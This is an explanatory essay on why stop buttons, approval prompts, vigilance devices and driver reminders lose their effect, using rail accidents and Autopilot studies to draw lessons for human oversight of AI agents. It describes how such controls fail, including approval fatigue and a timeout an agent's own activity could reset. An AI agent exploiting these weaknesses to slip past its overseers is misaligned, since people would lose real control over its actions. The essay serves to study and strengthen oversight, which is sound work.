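# Why human-operated stop mechanisms lose their effect, and what that means for overseeing AI agents

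## Stop buttons, approval prompts and timeouts, and why attention to them fades

Many machines are safe only if a person can stop them, approve their next action, or show that someone is still awake at the controls. Trains and industrial plants have relied on such arrangements for decades. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things, now rely on them too. These controls can keep working mechanically after the person using them has stopped making decisions. For example, a classic way to keep plant operators looking at their instruments is to make them log the readings. But Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated industrial processes, that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A complete log may therefore contain an abnormal reading that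 nobody registered. Similarly, a user can click "allow" on every request from an AI agent without considering any of them, and the record will still show that every action was approved.

### What the person has to do

A stop button, broadly, is any control a person can use to halt a running machine or agent. An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. A timeout is a rule for what the system does when a person hasn't responded within a set time. Trains have long had versions of the timeout. A vigilance device requires the driver to respond at intervals and applies the brakes if they don't, while a dead-man device is a pedal or handle that stops the train when the driver releases it.

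For human judgement to prevent harm, someone has to notice that something needs attention, understand it, decide what to do, and act in time. A stop button leaves all of this to the person. It doesn't alert them, so they must already be watching, and the machine keeps going while they think. An approval prompt usually alerts the person, and it gives them time because the agent waits for an answer. They still have to understand the request and decide whether to approve it, and a click isn't evidence that they have done either.

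The effect of a timeout depends largely on what happens when nobody responds. If the machine stops, the timeout works even when the driver has collapsed, because nobody has to act. A response, though, shows only that the driver can respond. If an AI agent goes ahead, the person has to notice its proposal and object before the time runs out, so the timeout works much like a stop button with a deadline.

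Operators often struggle to act in time because they first need to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once decides on very little information. She concluded that manual shutdown is usable where the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. By that standard, a stop button is a weak safeguard against an agent that can delete a folder in under a second.

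### Habituation, vigilance, complacency, lost skill and defeat

These controls lose their effect for several reasons that look much the same from outside. Separating these reasons matters because a fix for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe it as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli and distinguish it from tiredness of the senses or muscles, so a user who no longer reads prompts may not be tired. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, which applies the idea to rewards, lists its standard features. The response falls towards a floor as the signal repeats, falls faster when the signal is more frequent, and recovers at least partly when the signal stops for a while. After several cycles of repetition and recovery,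 the response falls faster or further. If approval prompts follow the same pattern, users will pay more attention to them after a week with few prompts, but that attention will fade again when prompts become frequent. Dissegna and colleagues also report that habituation can be specific to the place or situation in which it was learned, which gives some reason to think that an unusual prompt in an unusual setting would get more attention than another copy of the familiar one.

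The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. Research on it began after British airborne radar observers, hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, missed more and more of the blips on their screens as their shifts went on, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

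*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a test that Mackworth devised and reported in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step each second. Participants only had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Performance dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, except among people who took the break, who recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the initial loss at about 10 percent, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later studies, at least half of the final loss came within the first 15 minutes.

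It is less clear whether urging people to pay attention helps. In one version of the experiment, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply. In another, Mackworth warned participants to be on high alert and expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but their detection did not improve. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, treats the call as an interruption and groups it with rest breaks and feedback as measures that worked. It concludes that urging people to be attentive did not work.

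The same review shows that researchers still disagree about what declines. Some experiments found that observers become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, while others found only that they become more reluctant to report one. People may also stop looking during parts of the watch. The difference matters in practice because an interruption would naturally help someone who has stopped looking, but it is less clear why it would help for long if the observer has correctly learned that signals almost never come.

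Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. It comes more from the system's good record than from the time spent watching it, and it gets worse when the operator has other work to do at the same time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Many people who use AI agents are in this position, because they start the agent so they can do something else. One way to prevent complacency is to return control to the operator from time to time, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* gives as an example that experiments already support.

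Bainbridge's paper is best known for its account of how operators lose skill. Physical skills and access to knowledge both deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. She added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. She recommended practice, either through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or through time on a simulator. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because people so seldom have to intervene.

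Finally, people defeat devices that get in the way of their work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night operators would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless managers stayed to watch them. The operators knew what the switch did and preferred to run the plant themselves, so the cause was not inattention. She connected their behavior with the boredom of a job that carries heavy responsibility but offers no chance to keep up the skill it requires. This is a single anecdote, and it is more about automation in general than about a safety device, but the same reasoning applies to a user who is sick of approval prompts and turns them all off. Reminding that user to pay attention would not address the cause. The designer has to make the prompts less of a burden or harder to turn off, and making them harder to turn off without reducing the burden invites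 another workaround.

Remedies can also conflict. Observers in vigilance experiments detect more when real signals come more often, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports that detection gets worse as harmless background events become more frequent, even when the proportion of real signals stays the same. Giving a bored supervisor extra prompts about safe actions could therefore worsen detection, because those prompts are harmless background events. Such repetition also produces habituation. Rest breaks have limits too, since they refresh tired observers but do not restore lost skills.

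Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and recommend combining several measures. They suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if the planted errors are few and serve to measure attention, but how few is still unknown. The proposals draw largely on research into other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how well they work with agents. They also discuss approval fatigue, in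 which people who have handled many routine requests from an agent start approving them without examining them. It is probably a mixture of habituation and complacency, which is a reason to doubt that any single fix will cure it.

### When most flags are false

Even an alert, skilled person may learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

Suppose that a detector flags some of an agent's actions as dangerous, so that a person can look at them. A flag on a dangerous action is a hit. A dangerous action without a flag is a miss, and a flag on a safe action is a false alarm. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that concern a real danger:

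positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Now let the agent take 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. The detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous actions and flags 10 percent of the safe ones. On average this gives:

| | Dangerous (5) | Safe (995) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.95 hits | 99.5 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 0.05 misses | 895.5 correctly left alone |

The positive predictive value is 4.95 ÷ 104.45, or about 4.7 percent. Roughly one flag in 21 is real, although the detector misses almost nothing. The value is low mainly because dangerous actions are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, about one flag in three from the same detector would be real. With only 5 dangerous actions, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 10 percent of safe actions to 1 percent to get the same result. The problem extends beyond these made-up numbers. *System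 Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value.

Nobody needs to tell the person any of this, because the flags themselves are the lesson. At these rates the chance that 20 flags in a row are all false is about 38 percent, and roughly one person in eleven would go through their first 50 without meeting a real danger. And ignoring flags can be a sensible response, at least from where the person sits. Say that examining a flag properly costs a minute and always reveals whether the danger is real. Examining is then worthwhile only if letting a dangerous action through would cost more than about 21 minutes. For a deleted database it obviously would. But the person pays the minute every time, while the loss comes rarely and may fall on somebody else. (This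 is also why a high approval rate in a coding agent does not by itself prove carelessness: in this example a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of all actions.)

People respond to alarms roughly as often as the alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

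Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range in the share of alarms that were real. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The detector's hit rate and false alarm rate were the same for everyone, and only the frequency of faults differed between groups. Students responded to almost all alarms when nine in ten were real, but to only about 16 percent by the second half of the session when one in ten was real. Among the 35 students for whom half of the alarms or fewer were real, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice under the circumstances, though not with respect to safety. However, the scoring system penalized a missed fault no more than a false alarm, whereas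 with most real dangers a miss is worse.

The students in that experiment had no way to find out whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a check that took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The habit of ignoring alarms nearly vanished. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked almost all of them, though their arithmetic suffered somewhat. Making the check take about 14 seconds changed little, but in a further experiment additional work did affect how people responded. This is encouraging for approval prompts, but only where a user can quickly find out whether the proposed action is safe. A user shown a long command they cannot read has no such check, like the students in the first experiment.

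## Train drivers, dead-man pedals and vigilance buttons

A safety device in a train cab requires less of a person than an approval prompt does, because the driver only has to show from time to time that they are still in control, not judge a proposal. If they don't, the train brakes automatically, which is a good default because a stopped train is usually safe. The weak point is the test of whether the driver is in control. Railways have used devices that could be satisfied by a limp leg, a habitual button press or, in one case, an automatic horn.

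### How the devices work

A dead-man device checks the driver continuously. On the Tangara, an electric passenger train in New South Wales, the driver could operate it either by holding a foot pedal in a central position, where pressing too hard or too lightly tripped it, or by keeping the power handle twisted. If the driver let go of the handle without a foot correctly on the pedal, the emergency brake came on immediately and the motors lost power, without warning. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, an official report on a fatal accident in 2003, the device was designed to protect against a driver collapsing or leaving the controls, not to catch lapses of attention.

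A heavy bag can hold down a pedal, so vigilance devices also require the driver to act at intervals. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs et al., 1983) describes the German version, the SIFA. The driver holds down a pedal or button. After 30 seconds a lamp lights, at 32.5 seconds a horn sounds, and at 35 seconds the train brakes. Briefly releasing the control before the train brakes starts a new cycle. Releasing it for more than five seconds also triggers the brake, so the SIFA still works as a dead-man device if the driver slumps away from the controls.

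Task-linked vigilance systems count ordinary driving actions as responses from the driver. *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, an anonymous safety complaint that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published in 2024, lists the actions that restart the vigilance timer on one type of locomotive, including moving the power or brake handle, sounding the horn, and switching the headlights or wipers. A busy driver may therefore never see a warning. If the driver touches nothing, the system shows a light, then makes a sound, and then applies the brakes. American railroads call their version an alerter, and it has a reset button for stretches where the driver has nothing else to do.

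A train can travel a long way before any of these timers runs out. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) gives the British delay as 60 seconds without activity plus about five seconds to respond. A train at 125 mph covers about 3.6 kilometers in that time.

### Waterfall, 2003

On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train with 47 passengers left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. Shortly afterwards the driver applied full power and never shut it off. About 70 seconds later the train entered a curve at about 117 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h, and overturned. The driver and six passengers died. Investigators judged it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart condition.

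The dead-man device should have stopped the train, and its parts worked correctly when investigators tested them after the accident. The driver weighed about 118 kg, so the investigators asked whether a man of his build could hold the pedal in position while unconscious. They recruited three police officers of his height and weight, had them pretend to be incapacitated in a train simulator, and repeated some of the tests in the non-driving cab of a moving train. A person weighing more than 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal could hold it there with the weight of their legs alone. Someone of the driver's build could also do it with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee wedged under the desk or a foot wedged under the cab heater. A limp hand sometimes kept the power handle twisted too, though the investigators could not repeat this reliably.

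Measurements of the pedals suggest part of the reason. Setting a pedal took about 84 to 96 newtons of force, but it didn't release until the force fell to somewhere between 39 and 54 newtons. A driver who set the pedal and then passed out could therefore keep the train running with only about half the original force.

None of this should have surprised the operator, the State Rail Authority. In November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service, one of its instructors reported in a memo that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman", and that jamming his feet under the heater also worked. Two years later the manufacturer replied that it could not reproduce the problem. In March 1991 it accepted that the problem was theoretically possible, for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters, risk assessments and proposals for a vigilance device followed over the next 12 years, but the only change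 the investigators could find was to the direction in which the power handle twisted, which the operator had made to protect drivers' health. After the accident, the manufacturer's lawyers argued that nobody can design a foot pedal without limitations, and that the operator's specification had not required one. The first point has some merit, because a pedal has to be light enough to hold for hours but not so light that an unconscious driver can hold it, and drivers' legs differ a great deal in weight. But that is a reason to add a second device, which the operator had considered but not installed.

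Routine testing could not have revealed the fault. Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days a maintenance engineer pressed it until its indicator light came on. This showed that the pedal could detect a foot, but nobody tested whether it would release under an unconscious driver, which was the only situation in which it mattered. The operator's medical procedures were also based on the assumption that the pedal was infallible, which made medical checks seem less necessary than they were.

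The investigators also found that some drivers had been deliberately defeating the device. Drivers told them that colleagues wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Marks that fitted a flag stick were present in the rear cab of the accident train and in all 29 other cars that the investigators inspected. Eight cars had a gum-like substance, apparently put there to give the stick more grip. The investigators also heard about elastic bands and bags on the power handle. Maintenance staff may have caused some of the marks, but there were so many that the investigators thought drivers were the likelier explanation. The marks don't show how many drivers did this or how often, and there was no evidence that the driver who died ever had. One possible motive is discomfort, since the operator's files recorded drivers' complaints of injuries resembling repetitive strain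 from using the device. Drivers have also disabled devices that use a timer. Mok mentions two coal-train drivers in the Hunter Valley, also in New South Wales, who disabled their vigilance device in 2013 and read a newspaper while driving.

The Tangara also had a guard at the other end, with an emergency brake that worked like a stop button. He had to notice that the train was out of control, probably call the driver and wait for an answer, and then brake early enough to slow the train before the curve. He had about a minute, and no instrument warned him of excessive speed. Speeding alone was a weak sign of trouble, because at least 37 percent of trains exceeded the limit on that stretch and their drivers then braked for the curve, and he knew this driver to be careful. He had not been trained to recognize a runaway train, some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and he was probably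 tired. He told investigators that he realized too late that something was wrong, when the driver failed to brake at the usual place.

A study for the public inquiry concluded that a vigilance device of the kind already fitted to some other trains in the fleet would have applied the brakes in time to save the train. The margin was narrow. The NSW Ministry of Transport report notes that only task-linked, speed-sensitive systems could complete their warning cycle in less than 60 seconds, and that on other stretches of track a train could reach overturning speed sooner than that. It therefore declined to treat a vigilance device as a complete substitute for a reliable dead-man device. The response to the inquiry's recommendations was also slow, and the Australian regulator ONRSR and its predecessor published quarterly reports on it from 2005 until 2020.

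### Pressing the button without paying attention

The driver at Waterfall was almost certainly unable to respond to anything. In a 1997 collision between two freight trains in the same state, one train's crew passed signals at danger but kept acknowledging the vigilance device until the crash was inevitable. The official inquiry attributed the crash to inattention.

Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) reviewed the device in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*. A member of the crew had to press a button at least once every 60 seconds, or a light would flash, a bell would ring and the brakes would come on. They concluded that a crew can operate it largely automatically, without conscious attention. This was a case study of the equipment, not an experiment on drivers, but the accident itself is fairly direct evidence. Pressing the button doesn't depend on what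 the last signal showed, so a driver can press it on time every time without knowing that the signal was red.

Peter and colleagues went further by measuring brain activity. They first interviewed about 50 German train drivers, who said that deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness fairly common. Some described drivers whose eyes were closed, whose heads were dropping or who were snoring, but who still operated the SIFA a few times before the horn sounded. The drivers said that operating it became instinctive within days and second nature within months. Most released it in a steady rhythm, every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the first warning, and kept this up while concentrating on other things.

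The researchers then tried to reproduce this in a laboratory. Subjects sat in a dark, silent room with their eyes closed for up to 160 minutes, operating a real SIFA pedal while electrodes recorded their brain waves. The recordings showed repeated periods of drowsiness and light sleep, yet the subjects kept operating the pedal correctly. One subject kept up a fast rhythm and received no warnings while the recording indicated very low alertness.

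The recordings show a short burst of arousal around each release, beginning just before the foot moves, so they don't show that people can press a pedal while fully asleep. After the burst, the subject could sink back toward sleep within seconds. The SIFA was therefore testing drivers when they were most awake. Peter and colleagues suggest that people learn to rouse themselves in time with the device because the horn and the emergency brake are so unpleasant. They also regarded the device as an extra strain on drivers, some of whom blamed it for leg and back pain.

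This is good evidence that correct operation and low alertness can occur together. How often they do is hard to judge from the paper, which presents sample recordings without statistics across subjects and says that its results do not allow general conclusions. Sitting in a dark room with nothing else to do also makes people much sleepier than driving does. However, in an earlier study by the same group, people drove on monotonous roads at night with a simulated SIFA in the car, and even untrained subjects operated it satisfactorily while their driving got markedly worse.

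### An American study that found no habituation

*Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study, seems at first to point the other way. Nine experienced American train drivers each operated a locomotive simulator for up to six hours. The researchers treated the first session as a trial run and analyzed the other eight.

The researchers tested for habituation using one of its standard features, that an unfamiliar stimulus can restore a response that has faded. They played odd new tones at intervals and compared how quickly drivers acknowledged the ordinary alerter just before and just after each one. Habituated drivers would have been slow before the new tone and faster after it. The drivers took 3.52 seconds on average before and 3.75 seconds after, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody ignored the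 alerter for long enough to trigger the brakes.

This result is tentative for several reasons. The sample was only eight drivers, and researchers were watching them drive an unfamiliar route under partly unfamiliar rules. Several said this made them more attentive than on a normal day. The drivers could also hear ten or more reminder tones per session from the experimenter's laptop, and each tone may have interrupted any habituation that was building up. Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend repeating the work on real locomotives.

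The study's design creates two further problems. The alerter showed a silent five-second countdown on the screen before it made a sound. If the researchers timed responses from the start of that countdown, as their description suggests, the average driver responded before the sound began, so the data provide limited evidence about habituation to sounds. The drivers also had an average of 17.5 years of experience, and a comparison within one session would not detect any effect that years of using alerters had already had on them.

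More importantly, response times may be the wrong thing to measure. Habituation concerns signals without consequences, but the train stops if the driver ignores an alerter, so drivers will probably keep pressing the button promptly throughout their careers. They might stop thinking about why they are pressing it, though, and a fast response could even be a sign of that. Ozdemir and colleagues themselves describe a 2004 Italian study, by Pasquini, Rizzo and Save, of a driver who missed a stop signal despite having acknowledged a warning. That warning system usually gave uninformative or inaccurate alerts, and the researchers saw many experienced drivers keep a finger on the button, ready to silence the next one, which would have made their response times very short. Many pressed the button without looking at the display that explained what the alert meant.

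So the American pilot gives very little reason to doubt the German and Australian findings. It agrees with them on one point, that people keep answering an alert when ignoring it has consequences. People may well keep answering approval prompts too, because the agent does no more work until they click.

### Hoxie, 2014

Task-linked systems partly address the problem of drivers pressing the vigilance button without paying attention, since moving the throttle is better evidence of driving than pressing a button that does nothing else. But designers then have to make sure that a person moved each control that counts as evidence.

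At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a signal to slow and then a signal to stop, and collided head-on with a northbound train at Hoxie, Arkansas. The collision killed the two crew members of the southbound train and seriously injured the two on the other train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, concludes that the southbound driver and conductor had both fallen asleep. The driver had inadequately treated sleep apnea, the conductor had an irregular work schedule, and both were working at an hour when people are prone to sleep. The conductor's presence gave little extra protection because the same conditions affected them both.

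Sounding the horn reset the locomotive's alerter. This was reasonable as long as a driver had to pull a handle to sound the horn. But the train also had a horn sequencer, which a driver could switch on before a level crossing to repeat the required pattern of long and short blasts. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reports that the driver switched on the sequencer nearly five minutes before the collision and left it running for just over four. It also describes tests on another locomotive of the same series, in which every blast restarted the alerter's timer, although a person had initiated only the first. While the horn sounded, the alerter could not detect that the driver was doing nothing. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations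 to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* that alerters were responding to automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

The driver turned the horn off too late for the alerter to sound before the collision. The collision came 44 seconds later, and at that speed the timer ran for 53 seconds before the first alarm. The sources differ on how many warnings the sequencer suppressed. The Federal Railroad Administration counted two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded, while the Associated Press' *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash* reports that, according to the NTSB, the crew would have received at least three warnings.

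The NTSB listed the sequencer as a contributing factor in the collision, but the Federal Railroad Administration said it could not determine whether an alert would have prevented it. The driver had moved the throttle once while the horn was running and later switched the horn off, so he was still capable of small, familiar actions. Given the German experiments, he could plausibly have pressed a reset button in the same state. But a loud alarm might have woken him fully, and if he had slept through it, the train would have braked.

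The fault was simple to fix once people knew about it. Union Pacific modified the 40 locomotives in this series, which had left the factory with the horn wired this way more than 20 years earlier. Federal rules now require that only a direct action by the driver, not an automatic system, can reset an alerter. The rules cover lead locomotives that run at more than 25 mph, and have applied to new locomotives since June 2013 and to older ones since January 2017. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent would be a timeout that a script or the agent's own activity could reset.

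### Harder tests, cameras and automatic brakes

One response is to give drivers a task that is harder to do by habit. The driver of a locomotive without an alerter had probably fallen asleep before a 1997 collision near Delia, Kansas. In response, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation R-99-53* (1999) called for a "cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action" on every locomotive that ran on lines without automatic train separation. The Federal Railroad Administration had already tried to develop a device that drivers could not reset while dozing, but its contractor withdrew, saying that there would be no market for it once automatic separation arrived. The NTSB objected in 1997 that automatic separation would not be widespread for the foreseeable future. The lack of a working system contributed to the Hoxie collision 17 years later.

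There is little evidence that a mental task works better than a button. Dattel, Popkin and Pollard compared the two during day and night sessions in *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (2002), but the first phase of their study had only four participants, all students. A simple puzzle may also become automatic with practice, and a difficult one may distract the driver from the track.

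Australian operators have tried random timing. One, responding to the complaint published by the ATSB, said it had moved its locomotives to a random cycle of up to 65 seconds after two incidents. It argued that fixed intervals encourage drivers to respond by muscle memory. The system also limits how often a driver can restart the timer with the button before a warning appears. That should prevent the rhythm that German drivers fell into with the SIFA, but the operator cited no measurements showing that drivers pay more attention.

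According to the complaint, the driver seldom touches the controls on long-haul trips, so the warnings could come as often as every 25 seconds. Each time, the driver had to look away from the track to check that the flashing light was the vigilance light and not some other message. Task-linking therefore helps least on long, monotonous runs, where a driver is most likely to drift off, because the system is then little more than a button. The driver's worry about missing signals is plausible given the laboratory finding that frequent harmless events make rare ones harder to detect. The operator replied that its system met the Australian standard, and the regulator said only that it would discuss the timing at their next meeting.

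Cameras can monitor drivers without requiring them to respond. In 2016 a tram overturned at Croydon, in south London, and seven people died. The driver had lost awareness but, according to Mok, was still pressing down on the controller, so the dead-man device did not stop the tram. British tramways then began trials of Guardian, a device that watches the driver's face for signs of sleep or distraction. Mok calculates that such a system could detect a driver falling asleep in 2 seconds instead of 65, but this figure is for a proposed design and was not measured on drivers at work. The most recent American evidence comes from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, which covers tests in a locomotive simulator between 2022 and 2024. It finds that camera systems like those already in some cars have potential but need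 further refinement before railways adopt them. Neither source shows that cameras have reduced accidents. Cameras can also establish only that a driver's eyes are open and pointing the right way, so they would miss a driver who looks straight at a signal and misreads it.

*Freight train MR1 Signal passed at danger and near miss with HRV* (Transport Accident Investigation Commission, 2026) describes a freight train driver in New Zealand who passed two stop signals in August 2024. The driver had checked the day's bulletin and a location app and expected to meet no other traffic. While using a personal phone, the driver also missed the radio conversation in which a maintenance vehicle received permission to use the line ahead. The driver took caution and stop signals to mean proceed, and continued until a controller radioed an instruction to stop. Nobody was hurt, and the maintenance vehicle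 had already moved onto a side track. The driver was awake, so a device that tests only for wakefulness would not have prevented the error.

The Commission concluded that engineering controls could have prevented the incident, and that the operator, KiwiRail, had not fully adopted them. Such automatic train protection brakes the train if it passes a red signal or goes too fast, whatever the driver has or hasn't acknowledged. The NTSB similarly concluded that a working system would have prevented the Hoxie collision. Both judgements were made with hindsight about single accidents, but they require far fewer assumptions than the case for any vigilance device, because nobody has to guess how a sleepy driver would have reacted.

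*Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021) divides warning systems into three generations. The first only warns the driver, the second brakes if the driver fails to acknowledge the warning, and the third also monitors speed and brakes when the train is going too fast. The review recommends that the unsafe situation itself should trigger automatic braking, rather than a missed acknowledgement. In the 1997 collision in New South Wales, the crew acknowledged every warning until it was too late to prevent the collision, so nothing triggered the brakes in time.

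Automatic protection has drawbacks. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues warn that drivers with too little to do become bored and complacent, and that successive upgrades have left some cabs with a confusing array of controls and displays. Automatic protection is also expensive to install across a whole network. Haworth and colleagues suggested more modest changes to the vigilance button partly because collision-prevention technology was not considered feasible throughout New South Wales, and they expected those changes to reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Automatic protection also covers only the dangers that engineers have anticipated and can measure, such as speeds and signals. British drivers still have to look out for obstacles on the line, so it matters whether they are awake even when the train has automatic brakes. Automatic protection would make sense for AI agents too, but a railway can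 mark most of its dangerous places with a red signal, and it is much harder to list in advance everything that an agent should not do.

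## Car drivers and reminders to watch the road

Many new cars have what engineers call partial automation. They can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over without notice when the system can't cope. Car makers, like railways, therefore have to check that somebody is paying attention. Their problem is harder because a car may need its driver within a couple of seconds. Stopping is also a poor default, because a car that halts in a highway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it.

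### What the sensors measure

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the three main kinds of sensor that cars use to check on their drivers. A torque sensor registers a turning force on the steering wheel, so it can miss a driver who is holding the wheel still on a straight road. A touch sensor registers contact with the wheel, whether or not the hand is steering. A camera facing the driver tracks the eyes or the head to measure where the driver is looking. A driver daydreaming with both hands on the wheel and eyes straight ahead will usually pass all three checks.

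When the sensor detects no sign of the driver, the car issues a reminder, which usually becomes more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. Mueller and colleagues studied Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, on the 2020 Model 3. At that time it relied only on a torque sensor. The first reminder was silent and consisted of a small icon on the central screen, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. After up to about 15 seconds, the car added a short tone, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down. Autopilot then locked the driver out, so it could not be switched on again for the rest of the trip. Before the lockout, the driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel, rolling a small dial on it or pressing a stalk.

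Designers make the first warnings mild to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. The slowdown and the lockout are for people who would ignore a warning without consequences. In earlier research by Mueller's group, regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. So drivers have good reason to answer a reminder before it escalates, but little reason to avoid getting one.

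### What 14 drivers learned in a month

In the study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. After about 90 minutes of training, each of them used a Model 3 as their own car for a month while cameras recorded the driver, the screen and the road.

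They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. About 98 percent ended at the silent first stage. Only 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. The pattern changed over the four weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
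| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers' behavior around first-stage reminders suggests that they were not becoming more attentive, despite the 64 percent fall in escalated reminders. From the first week to the fourth, the share of time around these reminders that they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares they spent on other activities, such as using a phone or eating, and on looking at neither the road nor the screen each rose by 9 points. They still took a little under three seconds to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder began, but they took it off about a second sooner once the reminder had ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and were using the gaps for other things.

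The 26 percent rise in first-stage reminders probably understates the change. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. These were false alarms as a test of whether the driver was holding the wheel. The combined rates in the table suggest that reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from around 50 per 1,000 miles to nearly 190. These figures are rough because the researchers couldn't always see the driver's hands clearly in the video.

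The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road for a few seconds. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage reminder but only 56 percent of the time during it, because many of them looked at the screen showing the message.

Most of the evidence on lockouts comes from one driver, who had 12 of the 16. This driver responded faster as the month went on, and lockouts became rarer, so Mueller and colleagues regard them as an effective deterrent. That seems plausible, but four drivers are weak evidence for it. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases only two seconds later, so they may not have noticed or understood the message. A lockout also doesn't prove that the driver had let go of the wheel. All the drivers who were locked out had failed to respond properly to a series of increasingly loud warnings, but in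 eight of the nine lockouts with clear enough video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder began.

### Whether reminders reduce inattention

There is a reasonable case that the reminders help. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 48 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 35 percent in the ten seconds after it. Time spent on non-driving activities also fell, though only from 26 to 23 percent. Long lapses became rarer over the month, and other research has found that longer lapses carry a higher risk of a crash.

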